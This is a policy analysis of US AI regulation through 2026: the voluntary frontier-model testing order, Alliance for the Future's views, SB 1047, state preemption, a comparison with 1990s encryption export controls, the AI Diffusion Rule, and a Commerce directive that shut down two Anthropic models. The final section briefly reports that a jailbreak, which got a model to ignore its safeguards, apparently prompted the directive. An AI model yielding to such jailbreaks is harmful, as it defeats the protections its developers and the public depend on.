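Trump signed his own order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* says the order sets up a voluntary framework for testing models before release and expressly creates no licensing or approval requirement. Officials use classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, developers can then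 give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

The administration had shelved an earlier draft in May. Nonzero's *This Week's TACO* reports industry warnings that even this tentative step could have been "the camel's nose under the tent". Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* concluded that the June order, though formally voluntary, went further than any earlier federal intervention in the industry. That is debatable, since Biden had made reports compulsory, but Trump had moved a long way from his position of January 2025.

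This seems to lend some support to the slippery-slope argument, but Trump had already revoked Biden's rules, so the new order can't simply have grown out of them. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* offers a better explanation, which is that sufficiently capable models push governments into a national security response whatever their politics. Ng, who had opposed the 2023 threshold, wrote in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* that the new order was "a close call" but a reasonable compromise.

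In August the administration exempted open-weight models from the framework. The exemption matches what AFTF wants for open developers, but it makes little sense as a safety measure, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. It may reduce safety only slightly while American open models trail closed ones that the government has already had a chance to test, but it would reduce safety much more if an open model took the lead.

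### Punishing misuse

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) prefers punishing misuse of AI to restricting its development, and defends this position by comparing AI with cars. Legislators banned drunk driving without banning cars, and AFTF suggests there might be no modern car industry if manufacturers had been liable for every drunk driver and bank robber.

The point about liability is reasonable, especially for open weights. But American law also governs the design of cars. Federal safety standards have covered features such as brakes and seat belts since the late 1960s, the regulator can order recalls, and injured people can sue over defective designs. In 2021 Congress told the regulator to require technology in new cars to prevent drunk driving, although the regulator missed its 2024 deadline.

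The system does help AFTF's case in one way, because American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards and don't need government approval before selling a new model. The comparison therefore supports something like safety standards with self-certification and recalls, though recalls don't work for open weights. Such rules would be less strict than licensing but much stricter than what AFTF proposes.

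Drunk driving is also much easier to police than AI misuse, because it happens on public roads in cars with number plates. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with the developer, and the authorities may learn of the misuse only after it has done harm. Mowshowitz argues that controlling how people use AI would need more intrusive monitoring than controlling how companies train it. The government would have to check people's commands to every capable model, whereas large training runs happen in a few data centres. Because AFTF is so wary of government, the need for such monitoring should trouble it.

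AFTF could reply that it wants to punish crimes after the fact, not monitor anyone. Prosecution works tolerably well for fraud, since investigators can often trace the money and courts can order compensation, but it works badly against attackers in hostile countries or when the harm is too great to repair. Trump's June order told federal prosecutors to prioritize AI-assisted cybercrime, as AFTF would like, but he evidently didn't think prosecution was enough by itself.

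Narayanan and colleagues prefer to protect the likely targets of misuse, and they think controlling dangerous materials may be far more feasible than controlling access to AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers, for example, and programmers can use AI to find and fix software flaws before criminals exploit them. Biden's order included measures of both kinds, and neither stops anyone from publishing a model. Such defenses seem a more promising complement to AFTF's approach than criminal penalties alone, although they would mean new rules or costs for other industries.

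### SB 1047 and preemption

SB 1047 conflicted with AFTF's principle because it would have made developers of the largest models responsible for taking precautions against catastrophic misuse by others. Chamber of Progress doesn't give Metzger's reasons for opposing the bill, and he is not among the 228 signatories of the *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto it. Chau signed the letter for AFTF, and so did AFTF board member Guillaume Verdon, who expected "regulatory ambiguity" to paralyse small startups.

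The *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* called the effect of the bill's $100 million cost threshold "nonsensical", since computing gets cheaper and a competitor might train a similar model six months later without being covered. But the same effect spares small companies, which Ng worried a threshold based on compute alone would not do, so legislators can't fully satisfy both complaints.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later dropped its proposed new agency and its criminal penalties for false safety statements. He also shifted responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million fine-tuning a covered model. That change did little for open developers who feared liability for altered versions, because removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less. One reason Newsom gave for his veto was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the expensive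 ones the bill covered. Kaplan's figures give some support to Newsom's doubts about judging risk by size.

AFTF would prefer to take such decisions away from the states through *preemption*, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. It argues that one state's liability or licensing rules could restrict a model across the whole country. This is especially true of open weights, because a developer who publishes a file on the internet can't keep people in California from downloading it.

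Metzger took this position under his own name in a May 28, 2025 letter published by Alliance for the Future (2025). He urged Senate leaders to keep a House provision that would pause new state laws aimed at AI. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on consumer protection and civil rights. He described the pause as temporary, though the House had set it at ten years, and said it would give Congress "breathing room" to develop "thoughtful national standards". His letter is a little milder than AFTF's March response because he accepted that national standards should follow, but he didn't say what they should contain.

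The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the pause. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* notes that the pause would have eliminated nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". Trump then tried to achieve something similar with a December 2025 executive order, which lets the attorney general sue states over their AI rules and threatens them with a loss of federal funds, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* (2025). AFTF had suggested using conditional grants in this way, but only Congress can enact the broad preemption it wants.

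In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the National Policy Framework, its recommendations for a national AI law. Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* praises it as a serious effort to deal with "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones", and calls for one workable national policy in place of fifty contradictory ones. AFTF has a point that complying with many different laws is a burden. But Representative Lori Trahan, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, observed that there was still no federal law in June 2026 on how companies build, test or deploy the most powerful systems. If Congress overrode the states without passing such a law, it would remove most of the binding safety rules that American frontier developers face.

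## The comparison with 1990s encryption controls, and export controls on AI

*Export controls* are rules that forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. The federal government can apply them to AI without a new AI law from Congress. Opponents often point to the 1990s, when the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon and eventually gave up. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, told the Commerce Department that restrictions on open-weight models would fail in the same way and make American companies less competitive.

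Although Metzger took part in the 1990s dispute over encryption controls, no known statement of his compares them with AI regulation. AFTF's manifesto comes closest, likening AI to "mathematical equations, programming languages, or speech", but it doesn't mention encryption. There is also no known comment from Metzger on the export directive that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

### Encryption as a munition

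Before personal computers and electronic banking, strong encryption was mostly a military technology, and the State Department controlled its export under the same rules as missiles. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked within the United States but, as Froomkin explained in *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996), they could not export strong products or sell them to foreigners.

According to Reason's *Are Books and Brains Weapons?*, Netscape responded by making two versions of its web browser. The American edition had strong encryption with 128-bit keys, and the international edition had 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days, mostly with about 120 ordinary workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2^88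 times as long.

Phil Zimmermann's case embarrassed the government more. In 1991 he wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and let a friend post it online. It soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over suspected illegal arms exports before dropping the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan and turn back into a working program.

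The Clinton administration also tried to give people strong encryption that the police could still decrypt. In April 1993 it unveiled the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed, according to Communications of the ACM (1993). The chip encrypted each conversation with a secret cipher called Skipjack. It also sent a *law enforcement access field*, or LEAF, which contained the conversation's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's own key and would combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen.

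A receiving chip would decrypt a conversation only if the LEAF passed a 16-bit check, so a random LEAF had one chance in 65,536 of passing. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at Bell Labs, showed that a user could try random LEAFs until one worked, which took about 42 minutes on average. Skipjack would still encrypt the conversation, but the police could not use the LEAF to decrypt it.

Metzger explained this result to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy activists and programmers, on June 2, 1994. He described Blaze as a friend and called the attack "a slick piece of work". That August, when someone circulated an urgent appeal to Congress on encryption exports, Metzger told them to look at the date, because the appeal was old. Two weeks earlier, Vice President Al Gore had written to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted looser controls. *Clipper news* (1994) reproduces the letter, in which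 Gore agreed on the need for an export policy that "does not disadvantage American software companies". Metzger's messages show that he followed the dispute closely, but they don't set out a view of export policy that anyone could apply to AI.

The government retreated in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The new rules, which EFF's *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* lists, still favoured "key recovery" products that gave the authorities access to encrypted data. On January 14, 2000, Commerce let companies export most commercial encryption of any key length after a technical review. Diffie and Landau wrote in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) that the industry saw this as a victory.

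### What a government can contain

Critics of the encryption controls were right that nobody could contain published mathematics. Activists printed the RSA encryption algorithm on T-shirts, and a competent programmer could rebuild a cipher from a published description. Researchers have also published the basic methods for training AI, so trying to control those now would be hopeless.

Weights are different because nobody can work them out from a paper about the model. Anyone who wants them has to repeat the training or copy them. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Printed as hexadecimal digits, at 3,000 characters a page, it would fill 540 million pages, which is too many to export as a book. But it fits on a portable drive, and once Meta had posted it online, it was as hard to recall as PGP.

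The encryption precedent therefore applies well to weights that a developer has already published, but much less well to a closed model, whose weights a company can keep secret as long as its security holds.

Training a frontier model also takes scarce hardware, which encryption never did. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features on them. Governments can find and regulate these companies. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that modern states have much more power to lock down a technology than states had when printing spread, and treats the encryption dispute as an exception. The argument seems right for chips, since even a rich government can't copy TSMC the way anyone with a computer could copy PGP for free.

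Chip controls do leak. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that the controls have failed and should end, cites a report that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. However, a company would hardly go to that trouble if it could get equally good chips at home. Leaks are a serious objection to controls meant to keep every chip out of China, but a weaker one if the aim is to make large training runs slower and more expensive.

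### Costs at home and suppliers abroad

The encryption controls hurt Americans. Froomkin thought they probably slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States as well as abroad, even though Americans were free to use it. The controls also left a security hole. In 2015, fifteen years after companies had stopped needing export-grade keys, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use them.

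Restrictions on AI also cost American companies money. In April 2025 the government restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge. But Nvidia's revenue that quarter was 69% higher than a year before. When customers elsewhere want more chips than a company can supply, it can sell them much of what China would have bought. Netscape couldn't make up for lost foreign customers this way, because extra copies of its browser cost almost nothing to make and it never ran short of them. Chip controls therefore probably do less commercial damage than the encryption precedent suggests, at least while chips are scarce.

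Foreign suppliers did fill the gap in encryption. Schneier (1999) wrote in *International Cryptography* that officials first argued that no encryption products existed outside the United States. When studies found hundreds, officials said the foreign products were no good. Schneier called this nonsense, because cryptography was an international science and most of its conferences took place abroad.

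This part of the comparison is very strong for open-weight models, since most of the capable ones are already Chinese. It is weaker for chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the Biden administration's chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as contained it. The shortage surely pushed Chinese engineers to use their chips more efficiently. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. He had little reason to exaggerate how well American policy was working, and a company that learns to use scarce chips efficiently could presumably do even more with a larger supply.

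### Protection and attack

Encryption mainly protects the person using it. It can hide a criminal's messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but it doesn't help anyone break into a computer. Far more people gained from safe online shopping and private messages than were harmed because police couldn't read some evidence.

The success of encryption is little evidence that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or help a thief exploit them. Truth on the Market favors a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

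Encryption is only one possible comparison. RAND, a research organisation, examined it alongside nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering in a report on lessons for governing AI. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are physical, scarce and hard to make. Published weights are much more like encryption software. People who compare AI to nuclear technology and people who compare it to encryption are often talking about different parts of AI.

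### Are weights speech?

The encryption dispute led to an important free-speech case, *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak.

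In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. It wrote that cryptographers use source code to "express algorithmic ideas with precision and methodological rigor". Supply Shock, a Bitcoin newsletter, quotes this passage but credits it to Patel. The panel also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a decision. The full court withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, so the Ninth Circuit never gave a final answer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason.

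Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment also limits restrictions on publishing open models. This is harder to show for weights than for source code. Bernstein wrote Snuffle line by line, and another cryptographer could read it to learn his ideas. Nobody writes or reads weights that way. Weights seem closer to *object code*, the version of a program that machines run and people rarely read, than to source code. The Ninth Circuit panel left open the question of object code and stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive.

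Defenders of open models can reasonably reply that researchers share weights so that others can check and extend their findings, which is a normal part of scientific communication. People also communicate through material that takes a machine to interpret, as musicians do with recordings. A court might well accept that publishing weights has some protection and still uphold a narrow restriction on a model that made serious cyberattacks easy. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

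A general licensing system would be more vulnerable than a narrow restriction, especially if it had the same faults that the *Bernstein* panel found. None of this would protect chip exports, since selling a processor isn't speech. AFTF's manifesto calls AI "the Free Speech Issue of the Decade", but mostly because of political bias in chatbots and the risk of government censorship. It doesn't make the legal argument about weights.

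### Friendly countries and the AI Diffusion Rule

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) does not oppose all export controls. In its March 2025 response to the White House, it wrote that export policies should be "finely tuned so they target adversaries without damaging American interests". It wanted friendly countries to have access to American AI hardware and software, and warned that countries cut off from American suppliers would "inevitably" work with any willing partner, including China. Since AFTF also opposes restrictions on releasing open models, the controls it could accept would have to apply to chips and closed models.

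It didn't name a rule, but its obvious target was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office in January 2025. The rule put countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced chips fairly freely. China, Russia and others under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Everyone else, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel and India, faced limits, for most of them roughly 50,000 advanced chips over about two years unless the buyer got special approval.

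The rule also created the first American export controls on model weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to most of the world. Foreigners could still have used such a model over the internet, because that didn't require exporting the weights. The rule exempted published weights, along with closed models weaker than the best open one. As a result, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre in Warsaw, but not to post them online, where anyone could download them, including the Chinese military. Officials thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and no known open model had reached the threshold.

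On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department criticized the rule's treatment of friendly countries, much as AFTF had. The administration then put more effort into selling American chips and models abroad.

AFTF was probably right that the rule insulted countries the United States had no reason to antagonise. But "inevitably" is too strong, because Huawei had few chips to spare in 2025 and a country that hit its limit would have struggled to buy the same computing power from China. It could easily have downloaded a Chinese model, so AFTF's warning is more convincing about models than about hardware.

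AFTF also doesn't address smuggling and resale. If an American company can sell freely to a friendly country, a Chinese company can try to buy or rent the chips there, as Moonshot reportedly did in Thailand. The limits on the middle group of countries were partly meant to prevent this. Closer inspection of buyers and data centres would be less insulting, but it requires staff and would mean more of the official supervision that AFTF dislikes.

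In its less careful manifesto, Alliance for the Future wrote that America won the Second World War and the Cold War by accelerating dual-use technologies, "not restricting them", and that restrictions on dual-use AI models would cost American lives. In fact, the United States spent heavily on computers and electronics throughout the Cold War while also working with its allies, through a committee called CoCom, to keep strategic technology from the Soviet bloc.

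### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, which Willison quotes, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't separate Americans from everyone else at such short notice, so it turned both models off for all customers.

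Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that the apparent cause was a *jailbreak* (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. His guest, Chris McGuire, had worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House. McGuire explained that Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on one company privately, without a public rule. The part about foreigners in America relied on the concept of a *deemed export*, in which showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as sending it abroad. McGuire was unsure how the law applied to people who only used a model over the internet.

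This went well beyond the Diffusion Rule, which had controlled the transfer of weights but not ordinary use. It also resembled the encryption controls more closely than chip controls do. The T-shirts of the 1990s carried a warning not to show them to a foreign national, and the new ban kept Anthropic's foreign engineers from using models they had helped to build. A critique in Lawfare argued that a country can't secure its lead by excluding noncitizens when much of that lead came from abroad. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, argued for lifting the ban in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*.

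The government lifted the directive after about three weeks, according to *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, a post by the software security company Corgea. That would have been in early July. Mythos became available to roughly 100 vetted American organisations.

AFTF's complaint about sweeping controls applies much better to the directive than to chip restrictions. McGuire, who supports strong export controls, pointed out that the directive cut off Canadians while loopholes still let China get the chips used to make such models. But unlike AFTF, he argued that good domestic rules take time to write, and that a large lead over rivals gives a country that time. If China is close behind, he said, officials will improvise in emergencies, as they had just done. People who dislike hasty regulation at home therefore have a reason to support tighter chip controls that AFTF doesn't consider.

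McGuire also couldn't see how the government could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos if it took its own directive at face value. He guessed that open models would reach that level in about eight months, and wondered whether officials would then tell their developers to stop. The August exemption for open-weight models covers only the voluntary tests, so Commerce could still send another letter. But to stop a release, the letter would have to arrive before the developer published the weights, and Commerce has little power over a developer in Beijing.
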